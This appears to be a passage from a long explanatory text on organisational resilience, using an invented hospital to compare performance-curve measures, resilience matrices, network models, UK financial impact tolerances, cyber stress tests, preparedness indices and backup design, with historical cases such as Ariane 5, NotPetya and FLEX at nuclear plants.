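Baum wrote in 2018 that researchers on global catastrophes often neglect resilience, partly because they concentrate on prevention. He also discusses moral hazard, the possibility that people who feel able to survive a disaster will try less hard to avoid it. For example, some people feared that civil defence would encourage governments to try to fight and win a nuclear war. Baum thinks the effect is probably limited for global catastrophes, but says that nobody has studied it rigorously.

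### Joining resilience to reliability

In January 2026, Paglioni and colleagues tried to connect resilience with reliability, the probability that a system will work without failing for a given time under stated conditions. They divide resilience into a proactive side, which anticipates trouble and includes reliability, and a reactive side, which covers absorbing, recovering and adapting. Reliability is narrower than risk because it leaves out the consequences of failure.

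They argue that pursuing reliability or resilience alone can damage the other. Focusing too much on reliability can make a system brittle, while the spare parts and tight links that help it recover can expose it to the kind of accident Perrow described. They suggest investing in human operators, who can adapt to surprises without making the system less reliable.

Their main example is the Space Shuttle, and they attribute its more than 3,000 single points of failure to the pursuit of reliability. This is odd, because engineers usually add backups to make a system more reliable, and weight limits probably explain many of the missing backups.

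They also propose a score for reactive resilience:

$$\rho_r = (1 - q)\left(1 - \frac{t_{res}}{t_{mission} - t_{fail}}\right)$$

Here $q$ is how far the system's reliability after recovery falls short of its reliability when new, $t_{res}$ is the time recovery takes, and $t_{mission} - t_{fail}$ is the planned life left when the failure happens. Suppose one of the hospital's servers fails with 1,000 days of planned life left, takes 10 days to restore and comes back with a reliability of 0.95, compared with 1 when new. The score is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. If the same failure happens with 20 days left, the score is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, although patients go without the server for 10 days in both cases.

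The score therefore suits a spacecraft with a fixed mission better than an emergency department meant to stay open indefinitely. It also omits how often failures happen and how much service drops during an outage, so the hospital couldn't use it to compare a message filter with offline copies. Paglioni and colleagues call it a partial account that still needs validation and doesn't yet include the proactive side of resilience.

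### The choice for the hospital

A single assessment of risk and resilience by one team suits a system with few outside connections and well-understood threats, such as a particular model of infusion pump. The team needs only one set of figures, and the people who close a connection also see how that affects repairs. But the team can end up leaving the recovery part of the assessment blank. Aven notes that ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, doesn't address resilience, so a team that follows it closely may never ask how the service would restart.

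The hospital could instead run two analyses and have one person use both to decide. One team would start from threats and the other from lost functions, each using the method that suits it. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, makes a similar division, using risk reduction for known vulnerabilities and resilience for events that often give no clear warning. Running two analyses takes more staff time, and it fails if the decision-maker gets a probability from one team and a description from the other.

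Separate budgets make sense where recovery has repeatedly lost out to prevention, because managers can't then quietly move money from drills in working on paper to another filter. The drawback is that nobody has a reason to look for trade-offs like the one over the contractor's connection. The hospital could reduce that problem by requiring each team to get the other's approval for changes that affect it. Even so, a fixed split could keep money in drills when a cheap control would save more function-days.

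Separate analyses of risk and resilience under one decision-maker seem best for the hospital, which depends on many outside suppliers but is small enough for one executive to oversee both. To compare a faster restart with a better filter, that executive would need both teams to report in function-days, so the hospital would have to measure its recovery.

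## Measuring and testing resilience

The hypothetical hospital's analysts have estimated how often the records service will fail. They count the harm of each failure as four function-days, which assumes that emergency care stops completely for four days and then returns all at once. Real services rarely fail completely or recover all at once. Engineers have well-established ways to quantify reliability, but Paglioni and colleagues point out that there is no unified measure of a system's return to performance.

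### The performance curve

One widely used measure comes from earthquake engineering. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed plotting the quality of a community's infrastructure from the moment of an earthquake until repairs are complete, and treating the area lost from the plot as the loss of resilience. Let $Q(t)$ be the share of a critical function that is available at time $t$, from 0 to 1. The lost service is

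$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} [1 - Q(t)]\,dt$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the disruption and $t_1$ is the return to full service. If $t$ is in days, $L$ is in function-days.

Before drawing the curve, the hospital has to name the critical function and choose something staff can count. "Emergency care" is too vague. The share of patients who see a doctor within the time their condition allows is a better measure than the number treated compared with a normal day, which is easy to count but can mislead. If a coach crash doubles arrivals and staff treat as many people as usual, the number treated shows no loss although half the patients are waiting. The share seen in time would still not reveal that an attacker had changed the doses in the records, so the hospital also needs to check that the treatment was correct.

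The board then sets an impact tolerance. Suppose it decides that emergency care may stay below half its full level for no more than 24 hours, because neighbouring hospitals can take the other patients for about a day. The board should choose this limit before seeing any curves, for the same reason it should choose a risk criterion before seeing the estimate.

The table gives the lost service for a ransomware attack on the invented hospital under three sets of arrangements.

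| Arrangements | Performance curve | Function-days lost | Time below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offline copies, no paper forms | Falls to 0, then rises in a straight line to full over 20 days | 10 | 10 days |
| Offline copies | Falls to 0 for 4 days, then returns to full at once | 4 | 4 days |
| Offline copies, staged restoration, practised paper forms | Falls to 40%, then rises in a straight line to full over 5 days | 1.5 | 20 hours |

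The lost service in the first row is a triangle 20 days long and 1 high, so its area is 20 × 1 / 2 = 10. In the last row the triangle is 5 days long and 0.6 high, so its area is 1.5. Only the last set of arrangements meets the board's tolerance. But it takes a day longer than the second set to reach full service, so a target for "time to full recovery" would wrongly favour the second set.

Paper forms and faster restoration each reduce the benefit of the other. If a hospital takes 20 days to recover from an attack, paper forms that keep 40 per cent of the service running save four function-days, cutting the loss from 10 to 6. If it takes 5 days, the forms save only one, cutting the loss from 2.5 to 1.5.

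The area under the curve doesn't show how deep a disruption was or how long it lasted. The hospital would lose 1.5 function-days if emergency care closed for 36 hours, and also if it ran at 90 per cent for 15 days. The closure would exceed the tolerance and probably kill people, while the reduced service might only lengthen the queue. The board therefore needs both the area and the tolerance.

Some systems never return to their old level. Kott and colleagues allow for this by measuring several features of the curve, including the initial drop, the time to regain the old level, the time to reach the final level and the gap between the old and final levels. Suppose the hospital adds safety checks after the attack that permanently slow emergency care to 95 per cent of its old level. Then $t_1$ never arrives, and the loss grows by about 18 function-days a year. The analysts must either choose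 an end date for the disruption or count the slower service as a drawback of the new checks.

### The resilience matrix

The curve is simple to draw after an attack, but beforehand the hospital has to predict it or look for weaknesses that would make it worse. Linkov and Kott divide the available methods into those that score a system's features and those that model its behaviour.

The resilience matrix, which Linkov and colleagues proposed in 2013, is one of the scoring methods. Its columns are the four phases of resilience, and its rows are four domains taken from military thinking about networks: physical (equipment and buildings), information (data), cognitive (how people understand a situation and decide), and social (relations between people and organisations). Assessors choose a measure for each of the 16 cells. The invented hospital's matrix might look like this.

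| Domain | Prepare | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Days of paper forms in stock | Hours of generator fuel | Spare servers ready for use | Equipment replaced after the last failure |
| Information | Age of the newest offline copy | Records staff can read with the network down | Days to restore the records | Incidents logged with a cause |
| Cognitive | Share of staff who have practised on paper | Minutes taken to decide to switch to paper | Staff who know which records to restore first | Plans changed after the last drill |
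| Social | Agreements with nearby hospitals | Ambulances those hospitals will take | Contractor's engineers on call at night | Hospitals that share incident reports |

The hospital can fill in most of the matrix from existing records and a few interviews, so it takes little work. The matrix makes lopsided spending easy to see, such as when a hospital has three spare servers but no staff who have used the paper forms.

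Adding up the cells is more doubtful. If fifteen of them score 4 out of 5 and the cell for practice on paper scores 0, the average is still a respectable 3.75. An average treats the cells as substitutes, but paper forms are useless to staff who don't know how to fill them in. The scores also don't translate into function-days, so the hospital can't use them to compare a drill with a message filter.

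Linkov and Kott recommend a tiered approach. Assessors begin with expert judgement and existing data, then build a simple model of how processes depend on each other, and then a detailed model, stopping as soon as decision-makers know enough to choose what to fund. The hospital's reverse stress test, which listed how long emergency care can manage without water, oxygen and other needs, already covers part of the middle tier.

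### Network models

Ganin, Massaro and colleagues (2015), in *Operational resilience*, built detailed models and used them to simulate damage and recovery. They represent a system as nodes joined by links and calculate its critical functionality $K(t)$, which plays the same role as $Q(t)$. In most of their examples $K(t)$ is simply the share of nodes still working. Their resilience score is the average of $K$ over a set period $T_C$, the control time, and over a class of harmful events $E$:

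$$R = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{E}\frac{1}{T_C}\int_0^{T_C} K(t)\,dt$$

With full service set at 1, the average lost service is $T_C(1 - R)$. The hospital's worst and best arrangements score 0.67 and 0.95 if the control time is 30 days, but 0.97 and 0.996 if it is a year, which makes them look almost the same. Lost service measured in function-days doesn't depend on the length of the period, provided it covers the whole recovery.

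Ganin and colleagues' first model has 1,000 nodes in four levels, from 32 at the top to 644 at the bottom. Nodes below the top level depend on suppliers higher up. If a node's supplier fails, the node stops working unless it has a link to a backup supplier and switches to it. The designer can change the probability of having a backup link, the probability of switching at each time step, and the repair time.

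Losing one top-level node cut functionality to 0.97 at its lowest point and gave a score of 0.983. Losing five nodes at every level cut functionality to 0.8 and gave a score of 0.893. When ten top-level nodes (1 per cent of the network) failed and the chance of switching was 25 per cent, 60 per cent of the network stopped working, which cut functionality to 0.4 and the score to 0.728.

Backup links and the ability to switch helped most in combination. Doubling the probability of a backup link from 0.1 to 0.2 made no difference once the chance of switching was above 0.3, and increasing only one of the two soon stopped helping. A second laboratory would help the hospital little if nobody had arranged how to send samples there.

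Repair time had a larger effect than extra backup links. When repairs took less than a tenth of the control time, the score stayed close to 1 even if the chance of switching was only 5 per cent. This is partly because the score is an average over the whole period, so if every damaged node is back within a tenth of that period, even a total shutdown can't lower the score by much more than 0.1. The model still supports investing in faster repair, but its advantage over redundancy would be smaller if the score penalised deep losses more heavily.

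The second model joins two large networks that depend on each other, like a power grid and the communications that control it. A node stops working if the node it depends on in the other network fails, or if it loses contact with the largest connected group in its own network. Destroying about 15 to 20 per cent of one network brought down nearly the whole system. When temporary backup supplies covered about 40 per cent of the damaged network's nodes, the system recovered and kept working after the backups ended. With too few backups, it rose to about half its functionality, collapsed when they ended, and repeated the cycle. If real systems have such thresholds, a recovery plan with three-quarters of the resources it needs may restore much less than three-quarters of the system's functionality.

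Ganin and colleagues also applied the first model to the 36,902 software packages of the Ubuntu 12.04 operating system and their dependencies. When one package failed at random, the average score was 0.99975. Attacks on certain important packages, such as libc6, a library of basic functions, did much more damage. The same software can therefore look almost perfect or rather fragile, depending on which class of events the analyst chooses.

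Ganin and colleagues leave the probability of events out of the score because they hold that resilience should not depend on how likely an event is. The analyst simulates damage of a given size and averages over all the ways it could happen. But this average still gives every event in the class equal weight, which is a poor choice for a system with intelligent attackers, since they won't pick packages at random. The hospital could report separate scores for random failures and deliberate attacks, and let the executive decide how much each matters.

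These models need a map of dependencies. Ubuntu's installation tool supplies one automatically, but no hospital has anything similar, and a map drawn from official documents would probably omit the contractor's remote connection. Linkov and Kott say the need for data limits the usefulness of many advanced models. Ganin and colleagues treat nodes as either working or not and leave adaptation to later research. Their score therefore measures only part of the definition of resilience they set out to quantify.

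### Drills and live tests

A drill can measure part of the curve directly, without a map of dependencies. The invented hospital could use paper records for one shift, keeping the records service running in the background in case a patient is in danger. If 20 of 50 patients received care in time, the result would be 40 per cent, as in the last row of the performance table, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 28 to 54 per cent.

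With a five-day recovery, the loss could then be about 1.2 to 1.8 function-days. The uncertainty matters more for the tolerance, because the board can't determine from one drill whether the hospital meets it. If paper forms sustain 54 per cent of the service, emergency care never falls below half, but if they sustain 28 per cent, it stays below half for about 37 hours and exceeds the 24-hour limit.

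The drill is also likely to overstate the hospital's resilience. Staff know that it will end at six o'clock, while in a real attack they would still be writing on paper on the fourth day, with a growing pile of notes to type in later. The five-day recovery needs its own test, in which engineers load the offline copies onto spare servers and time the work.

Exercises vary in realism. In November 2022 Britain's financial sector held SIMEX 22, a two-day simulation of a technology failure at a large bank. British regulators also run CBEST, in which testers copy the methods of real attackers against financial firms' live systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024). American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts CBEST with the American focus on tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario. It also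 reports that the 2025 tests still found "gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses".

Live test attacks are good evidence about whether an intruder can get in and whether anyone notices. They are weaker evidence about recovery, because banks don't want testers to destroy a customer database just to measure how long rebuilding takes. The European Central Bank's first cyber stress test isolated recovery. Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement* reports that 109 banks faced a scenario in which every preventive measure had failed and an attack had damaged the databases of their core systems. The results depend more on what the banks say they would do than the results of a live attack.

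### Impact tolerances in UK finance

The law requires banks and insurers in Britain to set impact tolerances. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises these firms, explains what it expects of them in *Operational resilience* (2022). Each firm identifies its important business services, which are services to outside users that could, if disrupted, threaten the firm or, for larger firms, the stability of the financial system. Payroll is not an important business service, although it may support one. Important business services correspond to the hospital's critical functions.

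For each service, the firm sets the maximum tolerable disruption, always as a length of time and sometimes also as a volume or value of transactions. The firm imagines the service being down for a day, then longer, until further disruption would be dangerous. If that point comes after five days, the firm sets its tolerance at no more than five days. The tolerance has to hold at the busiest times, and the firm must set it without considering the cause or probability of the disruption.

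The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and markets, has parallel rules in *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*. Firms document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs, then test whether they could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" disruptions. Suggested scenarios include corrupted data, missing key staff and the loss of an outside supplier. Firms must fix the weaknesses they find, and the FCA expects them to report any failure to meet a tolerance. Firms had until March 2025 to show they could stay within their tolerances.

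This standard is threat-agnostic except in the choice of test scenarios. A firm sets its tolerance without considering probability, but considers it when deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to test. A firm that had never considered a simultaneous failure of its main and backup data centres could omit that scenario from its tests and still believe that it complied.

The rules also consider one disruption at a time, and the Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms not to take frequency into account. Suppose the hospital set a tolerance of 24 hours without emergency care, and the service stopped for 23 hours every month. The hospital would never exceed its tolerance, but it would lose 11.5 function-days a year, more than in a ransomware attack with no offline copies. An organisation therefore also needs a limit on the annual total.

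Both regulators recognise that restoring a service quickly can be the wrong decision. The Prudential Regulation Authority's example is a firm that can't be sure its data are correct. The hospital would face the same choice after an attack on its drug records, when two more days on paper could be safer than restoring records with altered doses. The faster restoration would still look better on the performance curve.

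### The Bank of England's cyber stress tests

Because firms depend on each other, the financial system could fail even if every firm met its own tolerance. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole system, has therefore set a system-wide tolerance. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an expectation that the system can complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in severe stress.

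The committee revised this tolerance after the 2022 cyber stress test. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes the test's hypothetical attack, in which criminals, helped by an insider, changed the payees on retail payments at two firms at once. The test was a desktop exercise with no pass mark, and it assumed that the disruption had already happened. It supported the committee's view that forcing payments through by the deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it, and suggested that some firms could not recover before a third party did. The revised tolerance allows for both situations.

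The 2024 test concerned settlement, the exchange of money and securities that completes a trade. Providers and users of large-scale financial services volunteered to model three versions of an incident: a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one and a longer one. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) reports that participants were good at modelling scenarios and planning their recovery, but most lacked a mature understanding of the system-wide tolerance or of how their own decisions could cause instability.

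Some firms chose not to process any transactions during the disruption because partial processing would make it harder to reconcile the accounts afterwards. Others thought that FCA rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritising some payments. The FCA replied that prioritising payments to protect the financial system is unlikely to break those rules, and that processing payments rigidly in order of arrival is more likely to do so. A written recovery plan would probably not have revealed this misunderstanding.

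The test also exposed a delay that firms leave out of their own recovery times. After an attack, firms may disconnect from each other to stop it spreading, and they want an outside expert to confirm that it is safe before they reconnect. Participants acknowledged that this could exceed both their own tolerances and the system-wide one. Suppose the hospital's engineers do everything on time and emergency care recovers to 80 per cent as planned, but the outside laboratory refuses to reconnect until the eighth day. The loss then rises from 1.5 to about 2.3 function-days.

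The Bank of England published common themes but not each firm's estimated recovery time, so outsiders can't compare the estimates with later incidents. The next test covers disruption at cloud providers and other outside suppliers. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the test began in April 2026 and its findings are due in summer 2027.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

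The COVID-19 pandemic tested one resilience score, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the index in October 2019, scoring countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first but went on to have one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

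Early comparisons were discouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index, and a separate evaluation of countries' health-security capacities, with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but only 0.31 and 0.37 with deaths. The correlations with deaths were positive, so countries with higher scores had, if anything, more deaths. Agreement between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that either is right, since both may rest on the same assumptions about what helps.

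Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated the comparison for the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom at different dates. Early in the pandemic the correlation between score and death rate was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the expected direction. An analyst who stopped in June 2020 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who waited a year, just as Linkov and Kott's comparison of two recovering systems can reverse when the period $T$ changes.

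Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, used both official COVID-19 counts and excess deaths, the number above what would normally be expected. They attribute much of the surprising link between high scores on the Global Health Security Index (GHSI) and high COVID-19 deaths to misclassified deaths, and to the older populations and earlier epidemics of high-scoring countries. Wide testing and accurate recording of causes of death raise a country's official COVID-19 death count, so a strength that the index rewards can make the official outcome look worse.

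The reanalyses counter the claim that countries with higher index scores fared worse, but they don't establish that the index predicts outcomes well. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, with little relationship from 2022 to 2024. The relationship weakened further when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, and in most years it wasn't statistically significant in either group. Splitting the sample makes any real effect harder to detect, but the index may have been measuring mainly how rich a country is.

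A 2022 study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet*, found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and infection rates. Trust in government and in other people was more clearly associated with fewer infections. These are correlations, but they suggest why a list of laboratories, laws and plans might predict infections poorly, since a country can have all of them and people may still ignore its advice.

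### Disaster indices

Indices of local resilience to floods and storms have similar problems. Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, note that few people have checked these indices against real disasters. They tested five American indices, three of resilience and two of vulnerability, against records from the south-eastern United States. Four predicted property damage in the expected direction, but only three did so for deaths and for official disaster declarations.

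The result is better than chance, and it means the choice of index depends on what the user wants to predict. An index that predicts damage well may be little help in predicting deaths. Bakkensen and colleagues conclude that the makers of an index should state its purpose clearly enough for others to test it, and that policymakers should be careful about using the scores to decide where to invest.

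The outcomes are also imperfect measures of resilience. Officials consider more than physical harm when they declare a disaster, and property damage depends heavily on how much property is in the storm's path. None of the three outcomes measures how quickly people got their homes, power or jobs back, though Linkov and Kott distinguish resilience from robustness by the ability to recover.

Many indices include few measures of preparation. *A comparative analysis of disaster risk vulnerability and resilience composite indicators* found that, on average, only 12 per cent of an index's variables measured action to mitigate or prepare for disasters, while 34 per cent described the social environment. Only 19 per cent of the methods included any analysis of sensitivity or uncertainty, such as checking whether places change rank when the weights change. A town can't change its average income or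 the age of its population much in a year, so a score built mainly from such variables is a poor guide to what the town should buy.

### What a good test would need

A fair test of the hospital's matrix would fix the scores and their weights before any outage happens, so that researchers can't adjust the weights to fit the results. The outcome should be function-days lost, and people who don't know the scores should count them the same way at every hospital.

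The test also has to account for the size of the shock, since a hospital that loses six function-days to a flood may be more resilient than one that loses two to a burst pipe. Researchers must include events that caused no visible loss, because a database of disasters leaves out the hospitals that were hit equally hard and kept working. They should also compare the matrix with a simpler predictor, such as the hospital's budget per patient. If the budget predicts losses equally well, the matrix doesn't improve the forecast, though it might still help staff find gaps.

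Such a test needs many hospitals. Researchers would need about 85 outages to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between scores and losses. If 3 in 10 hospitals lose their records service each year, as in the earlier invented comparison, 60 hospitals would have about 90 outages in five years. The researchers would actually need more, since several outages at one hospital provide less information than the same number at different hospitals. Hospitals could also change their arrangements over five years, so the researchers would have to score them again every year.

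An event that hits many organisations at once could show sooner which measures of resilience predict losses. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world within hours, including some in hospitals, airlines and banks. Because the fault was the same everywhere, differences in recovery time would reflect preparation more than the size of the shock, once researchers had adjusted for how many of each organisation's machines ran the software. Hospitals that had already scored their own resilience and timed a drill could have learned which of the two better predicted their losses.

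If budgets start to depend on the scores, the test has to be repeated. A hospital that knows its grade depends on the share of staff trained on paper can put everyone through a ten-minute video. That would turn the cell in the matrix green but leave the 40 per cent on the performance curve unchanged. A timed drill is harder to game, especially if the staff don't know the date.

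## Preparing a system to absorb, recover and adapt

With offline copies, staged restoration and practised paper forms, the hypothetical hospital would lose 1.5 function-days to a ransomware attack instead of 10. The hospital pays for these measures even in years without an attack, and any of them could fail during one. Other measures for absorbing a shock, recovering from it and adapting afterwards have the same drawbacks, and some can make things worse.

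### Compartments, spare capacity and reduced service

Dividing a system into compartments limits how far damage can spread. Ships have watertight bulkheads, and engineers split computer networks into segments so that an intruder in one can't move freely to the next. The invented hospital could put its infusion pumps, laboratory and office computers on three separate networks, so that malware in a clerk's email might stop the office computers but not the pumps.

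Compartments fail when the shock is larger than the designer allowed for. The Titanic could float with water in its first four compartments, but the iceberg opened at least five. The bulkheads didn't reach high enough, so water spilled over the top of each one into the next compartment.

Barriers between networks also get in the way of daily work. If doctors have to walk to another terminal for laboratory results, somebody will eventually ask for a direct link and the engineers will build one. The contractor's remote connection is an exemption of this kind. The hospital therefore has to check for links between its networks every few months, not only when the engineers first separate them.

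Spare capacity lets a service take on extra work without stopping, and how much it helps depends on how busy the service already is. Suppose the emergency department is a single team that treats one patient at a time, for an average of $s$ = 15 minutes, and that patients arrive at random. If the team is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, standard queueing theory gives the average time from a patient's arrival to the end of treatment:

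$$W = \frac{s}{1 - \rho}$$

| Share of time the team is busy | Average time per patient | With 10 per cent more patients |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 80% | 75 minutes | 2 hours |
| 90% | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 95% | 5 hours | The queue never stops growing |

These are long-run averages, so a surge lasting one afternoon would do much less harm. Real departments also treat the sickest patients first. Still, a department running at 95 per cent of capacity has almost no room for the casualties of a coach crash.

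A hospital running at 70 per cent of capacity pays its staff for many hours in which they treat nobody, so spare capacity is an obvious thing to cut when money is short. The American engineer David Woods and the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who helped found resilience engineering, describe a related problem as the "law of stretched systems". When an improvement frees capacity, managers use it to do more work, and the system soon runs at its limit again. If a hospital buys ten spare beds for emergencies, ordinary patients will probably fill them by winter.

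When capacity does run out, staff can deliberately drop some work to protect the rest. *Bolstering resilience* (Aslam, 2025) describes how leading financial firms plan to deliver critical payments first, or to move to a separate system with lower capacity. The hospital might keep treating heart attacks and send patients with sprained ankles elsewhere.

Running a reduced service takes little equipment, but managers have to decide beforehand who will wait. Some firms in the Bank of England's 2024 stress test thought the rules forbade them to prioritise some payments, and a hospital could lose hours to similar doubt. Reduced service also leaves a backlog of paper notes to type in and postponed appointments to complete.

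### Backups that share a weakness with the original

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. It carried two identical computers for tracking its motion, one as a backup. Both ran software from the older Ariane 4, and that software couldn't handle a number larger than any that rocket had produced. The backup failed a fraction of a second before the main computer.

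A second copy of a system helps when the first fails at random, but not when both contain the same error. Protiviti's *Third-Party Resilience* applies this to data centres. Switching to a second site may not help after an attack that destroys data, because the attack may hit the replicated data at the same time. The shipping company Maersk had about 150 servers that managed logins, each serving as a backup for the others. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that only one survived the NotPetya malware attack in June 2017. It was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline.

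Backups of a different design reduce this problem, a form of shared-cause failure. Paper forms are an extreme case, since no malware can encrypt them. But the hospital then has to train staff in two ways of working and keep supplies for both.

Designs that look different can still fail together. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, probably because different people found the same cases difficult.

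A backup with a different design can still depend on a part that nobody realized was shared. Bellevue Hospital in New York had backup generators on its 13th floor, well above the flooding. When Hurricane Sandy struck in October 2012, water filled the basement and disabled the pumps that sent fuel up to them. NIST warns in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* that resilient software is of limited value if the hardware has no backup or critical staff can't get to work.

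Extra parts also add complexity. Late in the construction of Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, engineers added zirconium plates for extra safety. In 1966, loose plates blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. The political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed to a similar problem with people, who check less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking too.

### Backups that nobody uses

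Equipment that stands idle can break without anyone noticing. Suppose the invented hospital's generator develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, a rate $\lambda$ of 0.2 a year, and staff find faults only by testing it every $T$ years. On average, a fault begins about halfway between two tests. The chance that the generator is broken when the power fails is therefore roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

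With one test a year, the chance that the generator fails to start is 0.1, the same as in the hospital's table of scenarios. With a test every month, it is about 0.008. The chance of losing a function-day to a power failure would then fall from 0.03 a year to 0.0025. The extra tests would take some fuel and eleven more mornings of an engineer's time.

Testing a backup only works if the test can reveal the fault. A generator that starts every month and idles for ten minutes may still stall when it has to power the whole hospital. A test can also leave the backup in a worse state. At Three Mile Island, the valves on the backup feedwater supply were shut when operators needed it, apparently because staff had not reopened them after a test two days earlier. The operators didn't realise this for eight minutes.

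Backups can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software code, accidentally deleted a live database. The company then discovered that none of its five backup and replication methods was working reliably. It recovered most of the data from a copy an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier.

### Portable equipment at American nuclear plants

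The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 was larger than the plant's designers had allowed for. Seawater flooded the emergency power supplies, cooling stopped, and fuel in three reactors melted. American plants also had defences against a list of external hazards, with a margin for each. The industry concluded that some chance of a larger event would always remain, even if predictions improved.

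The response was a programme called FLEX, which the industry itself proposed to the regulator, according to World Nuclear News' *US industry buys more emergency equipment*. The *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, sets out the method. Planners start with the two losses that matter most for a reactor, whatever causes them: a long loss of alternating-current power, including the emergency generators, and loss of access to the river, lake or sea that carries the reactor's heat away. They assume that both happen at once to every reactor on the site.

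In March 2012 the NRC ordered plants to plan a three-phase response, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Operators first rely on installed equipment. They then connect portable equipment stored at the site, such as pumps, generators, battery chargers and hoses. Finally, they bring in equipment from elsewhere and keep going indefinitely. Equipment from two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, is meant to reach any American plant within 24 hours.

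Each plant calculates how long each phase lasts. If the batteries last eight hours and connecting a portable generator takes five, the staff have three hours to spare. If fallen trees then block the road between the store and the reactor for four hours, the batteries run out before the generator is connected. The kit therefore includes tools for clearing debris. The hospital's reverse stress test followed the same reasoning.

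FLEX is meant to protect a function whatever the threat, but its portable equipment has to survive the event that disabled the installed equipment. Planners therefore still need a list of hazards when they decide where to store the portable equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guide covers earthquakes, floods, high winds, snow and ice, and extreme heat.

Regulators disagreed about how severe a hazard the store should withstand. After Fukushima, plants recalculated their earthquake and flood hazards, and some of the new estimates were higher. A draft of the NRC's permanent rule would have required operators to protect the equipment against the recalculated hazards. In 2019 the commission voted three to two for a rule that requires protection only against events as severe as those in the plant's original design. The majority thought the agency could deal with the higher estimates plant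 by plant. The dissenters' concern seems justified, since operators bought the equipment for events such as floods above the design level.

The 2012 guide is also limited by its assumption that a station loses all its generators but keeps its battery power. At Fukushima the flood also disabled the batteries at two of the three reactors that melted, and their operators lost most of their instruments. A plant in that position could still use the portable pumps, but its staff would start with much less information than the planners assumed.

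In 2012, David Lochbaum and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, objected that companies were buying equipment before the regulator had decided what standard it should meet. The guide does call for standards of quality, maintenance, testing and training, and NRC staff later endorsed a revised edition, with clarifications. The evidence that FLEX would work comes mostly from analysis, inspections and drills, because plants almost never lose all their power and their source of cooling water at the same time.

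The Nuclear Energy Institute sensibly left repair of a damaged plant out of FLEX, because nobody can know the plant's condition in advance. The plan keeps the fuel cool, which gives engineers time to see what has broken and work out how to repair it.

### Clean restoration after a cyberattack

*How to Survive a Severe Cyber Outage* (2024), from FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share threat information, reports that most of these firms have mature disaster plans but would be unlikely to survive an attack that wiped out all their systems and data. Part of the reason, according to *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs* by the clearing house LCH, is that engineers typically designed the recovery systems for physical outages, such as a fire in a data centre, in which the data remain trustworthy.

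After a cyberattack the data may not be trustworthy. NIST starts from the premise that intruders can get into a system and stay hidden, sometimes for months or years. Many of the techniques it recommends therefore don't depend on noticing the intruder. Some, such as redundancy, diversity and separate segments, are familiar from physical systems. Others include regularly rebuilding parts of a system from a clean source, so that an intruder loses any foothold there, and checking that important data have not changed, as the hospital does when it compares its records with an offline copy each day.

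A hidden intruder can also contaminate the backups. If attackers enter the hospital's network 60 days before they strike, last night's backup probably contains their software. Restoring a backup from before the break-in would remove the software but lose two months of patients' records. Many banks now keep immutable backups, which nobody can alter or delete. Attackers can't destroy these backups, but any software they planted before a backup was made stays in it.

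The Bank of England's *Effective practices*, published with the two regulators in October 2025, describes how firms deal with this problem. According to Aslam, firms test whether they can rebuild everything in a clean environment, starting with the operating system, then the applications and the data. They restore the most critical data first.

Suppose the hospital's offline copies hold 96 terabytes and load at one terabyte an hour, so a full restoration takes four days. If current patients' allergies, drug doses and recent test results fill only 5 terabytes, the engineers can restore those in five hours. They have to store that data separately beforehand, because nobody can quickly pick it out of 96 terabytes during an attack.

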